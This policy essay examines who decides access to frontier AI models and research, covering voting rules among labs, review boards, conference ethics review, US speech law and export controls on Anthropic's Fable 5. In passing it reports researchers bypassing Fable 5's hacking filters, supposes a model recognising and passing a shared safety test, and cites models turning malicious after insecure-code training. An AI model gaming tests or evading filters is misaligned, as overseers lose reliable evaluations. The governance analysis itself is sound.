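The third is a commercial tie. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often included major business customers when they chose who could use their most powerful models. OpenAI says that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, but a company can still need a contract to be considered for a model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* invites applications from organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements, with a separate plan for academic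 laboratories at US universities.

A contract has some value for safety, because it identifies the customer and gives the developer a way to enforce its rules. But being able to pay isn't evidence that someone needs access or can protect others, and the developer has an obvious interest in preferring people who pay. It would be better to choose who qualifies by need, and to give access first to those most able to protect others. A contract would then only hold users to the rules, and the developer could subsidise those who can't afford one.

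### Who gets left out

Independent researchers are the easiest group to overlook, because they have no institution to vouch for them. They can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red, so the newest OpenAI models respond to their security requests much as they do to any other user's. They also have little recourse when something goes wrong. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person reports losing access after more than a month because of a technical fault that OpenAI had confirmed. They verified their identity again, but the system declared them ineligible, and support staff said they couldn't change the result. Another user described the same problem. These complaints don't show how common such errors are, but a program that people rely on for their work needs someone who can correct them.

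Organisations outside the United States can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The government lifted the controls within weeks, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the government was still keeping allies from the most powerful models. GPT-Rosalind was also limited to US customers until September, when OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide.

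Limits on access have affected even official evaluators. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). If the release date stays the same, the institute would have even less time than the few days it has sometimes had.

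People who are denied access can turn to open-weight models, but these may be much weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American test in July 2026 in which Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 flaws in a web browser component. It never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, whereas the best closed models did so about 20 times with their safeguards off. Because of this gap, restricting closed models can still hinder attackers, but it also hinders honest defenders who are denied access. Both effects will shrink as open-weight models catch up.

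The US government's role in choosing users has made the criteria for access harder to discover. In June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this temporarily but objected to it as a "long-term default". In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the government was now deciding which companies could use the latest models. A White House official denied this, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

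Companies that the government accepts as "trusted partners" can use the most advanced models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. The administration has not published its criteria. It has also kept secret the framework for reviewing models before release that it completed on 1 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration previewed the framework to selected companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the administration to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about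 the framework.

Keeping a filter's details secret can make it harder to evade, but keeping admission criteria secret helps much less, because an applicant who knows they must prove they have permission to test a network still has to prove it. If the criteria aren't published, a small company that the government turns down can't tell whether it was rejected for weak security or for a lack of connections.

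## Who should make the decision?

Developers and the US government now choose who may use the most capable models, often without publishing their criteria. In 2019 Crootof listed other possible decision-makers: the research team, its institution, an independent board, a private or government body, and a national or international organisation. Crootof thought the field might need several, because each has different strengths and weaknesses.

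### What each candidate is good at

| | Knowledge | Incentives | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Know the work best, but often little about crime or weapons | Gain credit by publishing | Immediate | Mainly their reputation |
| Company or university | Can combine technical, legal and security advice | A company may profit from release or from secrecy | Days or weeks | Weak where its promises are voluntary |
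| Conference or journal | Expert reviewers, few of them trained to spot misuse | Wants strong papers | Months, and only after the work is finished | Answers to its field |
| Independent board | Knows what the developer shows it | Has little stake if the developer doesn't pay it | Weeks, if it already exists | Strong if members sign their decisions |
| Government | Has secret intelligence about threats, but needs outside experts | Protects the public, but also its own spying and industry | Slow to make rules, sometimes fast in an emergency | Voters and courts, unless it acts in secret |
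| International body | Can combine what several countries know | Its members are often rivals | Usually the slowest | Answers to governments, only indirectly to the public |

A company controls its model and can act quickly, but others can't easily make it keep its promises. In 2024 Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual document explaining how it had built and tested the model. Google published a simplified six-page version three weeks later.

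Companies could also regulate one another. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body for this, and *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* collects some objections. One critic asks whether the body would have any authority over a model that a company never releases but uses to build more powerful ones. Connor Leahy, who held back his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, opposes giving the industry any regulatory power.

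A government can more easily overrule a company, within legal limits, but it may have its own reasons for secrecy, as the NSA did in cryptography. An independent board avoids some of these conflicts of interest. But a board also has to see the work early enough to make a difference, as the bird flu case showed.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning and competent decision-makers can do badly as a group if each can act alone. Suppose ten laboratories have each built the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. So there is a 65% chance that at least one laboratory releases the model, and one release is enough to make it public.

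When several laboratories can each release the same research, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, even if none of them is greedy or careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. Something similar happened with GPT-2 in 2019, when several groups held back their replicas but two master's students released theirs.

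Letting any laboratory veto a release reverses the problem. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. A majority vote does much better than either rule:

| Rule for ten laboratories | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any one can veto | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
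| Six must agree to release | 0.015% | 0.16% |

The first two rules lead to mistakes equally often, but the laboratories can reverse a veto and not a release of weights. This favours a veto when the possible harm is severe.

The vote works this well only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Suppose they all rely on the same safety test, which wrongly clears a dangerous model 5% of the time, and the rest of each laboratory's 10% error rate comes from its own independent mistakes. The majority will then release a dangerous model about 5% of the time, over 300 times as often as in the table. This could easily happen in AI, since a model that can recognise a shared test could wrongly pass it at every laboratory.

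The chance of a mistake also depends on how harmful the release would be. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each decision-maker estimates a release's value as its true value *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is at most *x*, the chance that at least one of *N* decision-makers wrongly thinks a harmful release is beneficial is

1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the chance of a release is about 50% with four laboratories and 82% with ten. If the true value is −3, the chance with ten laboratories is only 1.3%. So the curse is worst when the harm is small compared with the laboratories' errors. This is little reassurance about rare catastrophes, because estimates of those can differ by a factor of 80 or more.

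### Lifting the curse

A laboratory can correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone. If it would be the only one to release a model, it should consider what the others may have noticed and require a larger expected benefit before going ahead. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. Each decision-maker should then act only if it estimates the value at 0.54 or more when there are two of them, or at about 1 or more when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect rational decision-makers.

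Few people can do this calculation in practice, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler rules. Laboratories could follow existing laws and customs that prevent anyone from acting alone, or they could hold a vote. If they can't talk to each other, perhaps because discussing the finding would spread it, each could hold back unless it thinks a majority would agree to act. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that a laboratory may believe the majority is wrong but should still go along with it.

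Deciding who should vote is harder. Limiting the vote to those able to release the model leaves out the laboratories that thought it too dangerous to build, which biases the result towards release. It also leaves out everyone else the release could harm.

Countries face the same problem. If each sets its own rules, the country with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it. An international body could decide for all of them, but not if every member has a veto. Bostrom and colleagues use the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, as an example of the reverse problem, in which one member can block what the others support.

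People who act alone have also done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action usually turns out well. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such action may have done more good than harm in the past, when people deferred too much to authority. They think science now rewards originality enough to make the curse more dangerous.

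That seems especially true of AI, where researchers get credit for publishing and companies make money from releases. Ellsberg's case is a good argument for protecting an employee who reveals that a company ignored a danger, but a much weaker one for letting that employee post the model's weights, because the public can judge the company's conduct without the weights.

### When safety is a cover for secrecy

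A company that calls its research too dangerous to publish may really be hiding it from competitors. Crootof calls this the pretext problem and proposes that developers say publicly what a system can do and why they are withholding parts of it. Outsiders can then weigh the danger against the commercial value of secrecy and criticise weak excuses, which also helps the field work out its norms.

Reasons for withholding research have to be specific if others are to check them. In 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications", as quoted by Wasil and colleagues. A reader can't tell which of these details OpenAI would have published if it had no competitors. A separate reason for each item would be easier to check.

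It also helps if researchers give their reasons when they restrict access. Wasil and colleagues want researchers who put a paper in a private archive to add a short "security statement" explaining why, and to publish the statement when the paper comes out. If the archive time-stamps the statement too, nobody can invent a better reason afterwards. A company with a genuine security concern should be willing to show the work in confidence to an outsider who doesn't compete with it.

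Sometimes the reported motive is commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that the company placed a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic. Researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

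All three articles draw on the Financial Times, so they don't confirm one another. Still, seven scientists are enough to make a slowdown credible. The reporting is evidence of commercial secrecy, but it doesn't show that DeepMind used safety as an excuse. Outsiders may be unable to tell a six-month commercial embargo from a six-month security delay, which is a good reason to ask companies which one they are imposing.

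### Review boards inside companies

Wasil and colleagues recommend that each leading AI company set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with at least one member from each of the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would consult the board early, ideally before a large training run or writing a paper. When researchers wanted to publish a paper, board members would read the abstract, skim the relevant parts and exempt the paper if it was clearly harmless. Otherwise, they would study it in full and advise the company's leaders to publish it, withhold it or remove some details. The board would also review decisions to share models.

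The board could have a deadline of, say, two weeks to avoid long delays. Wasil and colleagues expected a board to choose only three to ten major decisions for full review, judging by how much companies were publishing at the time. Researchers would first fill in a questionnaire about the risks, benefits and alternatives to full disclosure. The questionnaire could make them think, but Wasil and colleagues warn that researchers might treat it as a formality or use it to justify a decision they had already made.

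The board's main weakness is that its members work for the company and may expect retaliation if they oppose a release that its leaders want. Wasil and colleagues let each company choose whether the board's decisions are binding. If the decisions are only advisory, the leaders learn more about the risks but still have the same reasons to ignore them.

A binding board needs a sensible voting rule. If three members each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe paper dangerous, giving each member a veto would block 27% of safe papers, while requiring a majority to block would stop 2.8%. But colleagues who share an employer and rely on the same tests will probably make some of the same mistakes. An outside member would help with both shared mistakes and the fear of retaliation.

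### Ethics review at conferences

Conferences review far more papers than any company board could. In 2020 NeurIPS began letting reviewers flag papers that raised ethical concerns, and sent those with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the advisers received 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors revise the discussion of the work's impact or remove problematic data.

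The next year NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers, and the chairs said the aim was to educate authors, not police them. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Many concerns were about privacy, bias or consent, but some were about misuse, such as authors describing attacks on systems in public use without properly warning the operators first. The chairs made eight acceptances conditional on changes, and all eight papers eventually got in. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

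Whether a NeurIPS paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. The conference gave 882 submissions to two separate committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Some reviewers flagged papers just because they disliked them, and the chairs had to search by keyword for risky papers that all the reviewers had missed. In 2022 NeurIPS found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 papers flagged in its main track.

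A flag often has little effect once a conference has rejected the paper. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied ICLR, another large AI conference, where the number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They found 446 flagged papers that were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere. The papers' authors had changed nothing related to the concern in 217 cases and had mainly changed how they discussed it in 153. They had changed the methods or procedures in question in only 76 cases (17%), for instance by removing personal identifiers or limiting access to data.

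In the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. But the 83% who didn't change their methods and procedures weren't necessarily wrong. Many flags at NeurIPS were mistaken, and some at ICLR probably were too. The study also doesn't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag.

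Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any concerns flagged earlier, so that an independent reviewer can check whether they remain. They also propose an ethics review before researchers collect data and run experiments. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that extra review can delay decisions and is open to abuse.

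Conferences also have little power to keep research secret. ICLR publishes all submissions after its decisions, even those it rejects, so rejecting a dangerous paper doesn't stop people from reading it. Journals have a little more power, because a manuscript may still be private when it reaches them. Bostrom and colleagues note that after two worrying biology studies in the early 2000s, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that is especially easy to misuse. But authors can still post papers online after a journal rejects them.

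### A signed form for each restriction

A board that only reviews plans to publish may stop dangerous papers, but it won't notice excessive secrecy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) suggests making openness the default in AI safety research and requiring authors to get a committee's approval before they withhold any of their work.

The committee includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert on the subject. If the necessary knowledge is a trade secret, a company's own safety team can replace the outside expert. But any study that claims to reduce a catastrophic risk still needs a named outside reviewer. The committee completes and signs a form with five parts. For example, a university team that had found a cheap way to remove the safety training from open-weight models might write:

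1. **Who could misuse the work, how, and on what scale?** Anyone with a copy of such a model could make it answer dangerous questions.
2. **How plausible and how serious is the harm?** The method is cheap and reliable, but similar ones are already public.
3. **What would reduce the danger?** The team could explain the weakness without publishing its code.
4. **How much will the team disclose?** Navaie's four options are to publish everything, publish with parts removed, share with vetted outsiders, or delay. The team publishes a paper without the code, which it gives to vetted researchers.
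5. **When will the committee reconsider?** In six months, or sooner if someone else publishes the method.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then lists the kinds of material the team has withheld, the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering the restriction, and who signed. Anyone can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the date for reconsidering has passed. If someone objects, a new committee carries out a second review, and at least half of its members are people who took no part in the first.

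This goes further than Crootof's remedy, because outsiders learn who made the decision and have a way to challenge it. But the form has no part on what people lose when a team withholds its work, so a committee could complete it without considering the benefits of publication. Signing may also make members too cautious, since people are more likely to blame them for a harmful release than for a discovery that nobody made. A sixth part on lost benefits would help. Navaie tried the wider code's scoring system on eight published papers, but that doesn't show how well such committees would decide.

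### A public register of decisions

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register for decisions to go ahead. Before releasing a model, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the release. Later it would add what happened. The register would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, because these can determine whether a model is released long before anyone discusses releasing it.

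The public would see a summary of who was responsible and whether anyone had objected. The name of anyone who had overridden a warning would also be public. An outside supervisor would see the full record, including the names of the objectors, so that junior staff could speak up without being punished. The company could leave other information out of the summary only for a stated reason and period.

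After a serious failure, reviewers would judge how the person made the decision as well as the outcome. They would check whether that person had disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. If reviewers judged only the outcome, people might choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

A company can start a register on its own, but outsiders can't tell whether it is complete until there is a supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay the supervisor from a fund that all participating companies contribute to, and let it stop certain large training runs and releases. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI made the same commitment. But as far as Rosenbacke and colleagues could see, no laboratory had said who outside the company could stop anything.

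A veto over releases would sometimes block a safe model. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest short emergency stops that only an independent body can extend, with a fast appeal. A supervisor may also fail to use its power. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. Their case rests mostly on comparisons with banking, aviation and medicine, and they acknowledge that their measures may not work for AI. The register is still worth trying, because it costs little and doesn't require a company to reveal how its models work. It would be most useful alongside Navaie's log, because outsiders could then look for both excessive restrictions and releases that shouldn't have happened.

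### Developers or the organisations that use their models

A hospital or bank with access to a model may let it send messages, move data or change other systems. Someone then has to decide whether a particular action may go ahead. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) asks whether the model's developer or its deployer (the organisation that uses it) should have the final say.

The developer usually knows most about what the model can do and how it fails. It can see a new danger before anyone else and act before the capability spreads. But it may not know the deployer's contracts, local laws or internal rules. Wang's main objection to letting the developer decide is that it would have "authority without consequence", since the deployer is accountable for what happens.

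Wang compares the two using six criteria:

- whether whoever decides also bears the consequences
- whether they understand the local situation
- whether the arrangement works across different companies' software
- whether it leaves a record that others can check
- whether it makes use of the developer's early view of new dangers
- whether it avoids concentrating power

Developers see dangers early, which is a reason to let them decide, but Wang thinks the other criteria mostly favour deployers. Wang finds that public guidance in the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada gives deployers a large role, while the European Union puts more duties on developers. Wang concludes that developers should have strong control over the release of dangerous capabilities, and that deployers should make the final decisions about particular actions within their organisations.

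This division makes sense for ordinary business decisions. A bank knows better than an AI company whether to approve a loan. OpenAI's Daybreak program already lets each approved business choose which employees get access.

The case for letting the deployer decide is weaker for misuse, because the victims are often outsiders. If a security company uses a model to break into a stranger's network, the stranger suffers most of the harm, so Wang's first criterion no longer favours the deployer. The developer should be able to refuse the request or close the account, even if the customer has approved the action. A developer that has published the weights can do neither, so whoever runs a copy decides how to use it.

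## What may a government restrict, and by what procedure?

A government can overrule a developer only if the law gives it the power. In the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, the First Amendment also forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. The amendment doesn't limit private decisions, so a company can withhold its own research for any reason. But when officials want to stop a release, judges may have to decide whether a paper, program or set of weights counts as speech.

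### Code and weights as speech

Research papers are the easiest case. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect AI research at universities, because courts have long protected academic freedom. It probably protects research at companies too, though perhaps less strongly.

The best-known cases about software concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption programs as weapons that needed an export licence, and posting one online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, an academic, wanted to publish his encryption method, Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He argued that the licence rule kept him from teaching and discussing his own work. A district court agreed in 1996 that his code was speech, and an appeals court ruled for him in 1999, partly because the rule gave officials almost unlimited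 discretion. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. In 2000 another appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they assess the government's reasons for regulating it. Eric Corley's magazine had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. In 2001 a third court accepted that code can express ideas, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the law was aimed at what the program did.

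No court has settled whether model weights are speech. Mark and Scher think they probably aren't. The algorithms that train a model are likely to be protected, because engineers discuss them and write them in languages that other people can read. But nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. Weights are instructions to a machine, which makes them more like object code, the form of a program that computers run. The appeals court in Bernstein's case left open whether object code is protected, because Snuffle didn't involve any, although Mark and Scher say the court refused to protect it.

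Opponents of regulation reply that a language model's function can't be separated from expression, since its function is to produce language. The judges in Corley's case also remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would be as protected as one in English, so the fact that people can't read weights isn't enough to show that they are unprotected. Mark and Scher have a stronger argument, which is that researchers don't use the numbers to communicate with each other. But Corley lost even though the court treated his code as speech, and a government might win in the same way if it could show what a set of weights enables people to do.

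For a hosted service, the question is whether the model's output is protected speech. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has rights of its own, but they expect courts to treat text that people produce with it as those people's speech. Readers have rights too, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. An order to switch off a chatbot could therefore restrict its users' speech even if the model's weights aren't speech.

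### The hydrogen bomb article and the Atomic Energy Act

When the government forbids someone to publish, lawyers call it a prior restraint, and US courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, and lost. The test that came out of the case is whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. It wasn't enough that the papers were classified or that officials cited national security.

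The government passed that test once, in 1979, when a district judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that people must be alive to benefit from free speech. When a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the ban ended without a ruling from a higher court. The case is therefore a weak precedent, and it shows that a ban on one publisher achieves little when others have the same knowledge.

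That ban was based on the Atomic Energy Act, which since 1946 has made certain information about nuclear weapons and materials secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone at a university who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that industry could develop nuclear power. It allowed officials to declassify information that would pose no "undue risk", and told them to encourage the exchange of ideas as far as security allowed.

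Mark and Scher see the Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. It shows that Congress can classify private research and provide a way to declassify it later. But its drafters could describe the dangerous subject fairly narrowly, whereas the same advance in AI training might improve both a translation program and a hacking tool. Much of the protection also came from physical barriers, since someone who learned how to build a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium. Mark and Scher admit that the barriers to building AI are much lower.

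Enforcement would also be difficult. Prosecutors who charge someone with leaking a secret may have to reveal more of it at trial, so officials often punish leaks quietly instead. Mark and Scher point to Jack Teixeira, who shared classified documents about the war in Ukraine on the chat service Discord. The police caught him only after the documents had spread.

### Banning research and licensing models

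Mark and Scher mainly argue that US courts would treat a ban on publishing research very differently from a system for approving models. They favour restricting dangerous AI and want laws that would survive a lawsuit.

If the government classified AI research and then stopped a scientist from publishing it, that would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case. In 1979 everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do, but Mark and Scher (2025) found no comparable demonstration for AI and no clear precedent for banning speech because of a speculative risk, even extinction. Classification could still be upheld in narrow cases, such as a paper with working instructions for an attack that nobody could stop, but not as a blanket rule for a field.

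A law that required approval before a company released a model would be an administrative prior restraint, like a city's permit for a parade. Courts accept such systems more readily, provided they have four safeguards:

1. The government sets clear standards for approving or refusing.
2. It decides promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

The level of scrutiny also depends on whether the law targets particular content. A law that singles out certain content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that applies regardless of content needs only a substantial connection to an important interest, and courts might not require the four safeguards. Mark and Scher expect AI safety rules to include both kinds. They are optimistic about both because courts have upheld restrictions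 on software for making untraceable guns, and the Supreme Court has let Congress ban even peaceful training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.

Critics answer that safety tests actually test what a model says. Training can also have side effects. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. A company that retrained its model to get approval might therefore change what the model says about politics. Mark and Scher reply that the aim is to prevent harmful conduct, unlike the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. That distinction is fair as long as officials have to follow it. The first safeguard is so important because officials who could refuse approval for any reason could demand political changes and call them safety.

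The fourth safeguard is harder to fit with the licensing Mark and Scher want, which would require companies to demonstrate that a model is safe, as drug makers do for drugs. If the government has to justify a refusal, an official may not be able to refuse a license just because nobody has ruled out a danger. One solution would be to require developers to share their test results and give officials access to the model, but let officials refuse only if they can point to a specific danger in that evidence.

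### Authority from Congress and a fair hearing

An agency also needs permission from Congress. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a plan to shift power generation away from coal, because Congress hadn't clearly authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to make a decision of such economic importance. Two years later the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can restrict open weights, restrict access to hosted models in general or classify AI research. They also reject the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for reporting rules on AI, as a basis for such restrictions, because Congress meant it to secure supplies for defence and not to keep products from the public.

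An agency with authority may still be too slow. The White House can take 90 days to review a major rule before the public sees it. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. If the agency wants to send companies a standard questionnaire, the approval steps Mark and Scher list add up to another 268 days, though some could overlap with the rest. There are exceptions for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs, and Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of the delays. Public comment is tedious, but it is how small developers and independent researchers find out about a rule and object to it.

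Finally, the Constitution guarantees due process, which normally requires the government to give people notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before taking away something they are entitled to. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. A company whose model is already on the market could make a similar argument. In an emergency, the government may act before holding a hearing, as when inspectors seize spoiled food. Officials must also have a rational basis for treating one company worse than others like it, though companies rarely win on that ground.

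### How far export controls reach

Export controls let the government act faster, because Congress has already passed the law and officials can apply it to a single company. The Commerce Department does this by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used these letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

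Software fits these rules less well. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that officials might try to control: a model's weights, dangerous output such as attack code, and any use of the model at all. Weights are the clearest case, though users of a hosted service never receive them. Control over any use at all is the hardest to justify.

Technology can be exported without leaving the country. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California, the law can treat that as an export to the person's home country. This applies only if the technology is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. In three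 opinions from 2009 to 2014, it also said that using software over the internet isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the controls to such use, which suggests that many lawmakers think current law doesn't cover it.

The government's best argument for restricting access to a model's answers is that users can train a copy of the model on them. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. However, the rules for foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct source code from it, so it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

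These rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so a company that has published its weights may be safer from export controls than one that keeps them on its own computers and checks who uses them.

### Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the Trump administration tried both a voluntary system and export controls within two weeks. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). His stated reasons were that advanced AI strengthens the country but creates new security problems, and that heavy regulation would hold back innovation.

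The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a system for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are covered. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and they can help the government pick those partners.

Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. Under the signed order, nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't base such a requirement on that section, but the clause doesn't stop them from basing one on other laws. Another clause prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order.

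### The action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of trusted partners, much as Mythos Preview had in April.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. According to the text quoted by News Times (2026), the company would need a licence until further notice to provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person". The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, and since it couldn't check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

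Dawn reported that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials had also learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got around Fable's filters. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method could make the model work as a cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

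Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method very differently, as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. The company had received only spoken evidence from the government, and the letter gave no details. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no leading company could release anything.

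Others objected to the legal basis. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave officials some grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls a rule covering every foreigner in the world unprecedented. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Trump refused even the British prime minister's request for an exemption. It also quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, as saying that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Rozenshtein, by contrast, found the legal theory plausible at first sight, but thought a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

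On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter for the evidence behind the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, what would have to change for the restriction to end, and whether the department had followed the legal procedure for notifying the public. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

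On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and had agreed to work with the government on future releases, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

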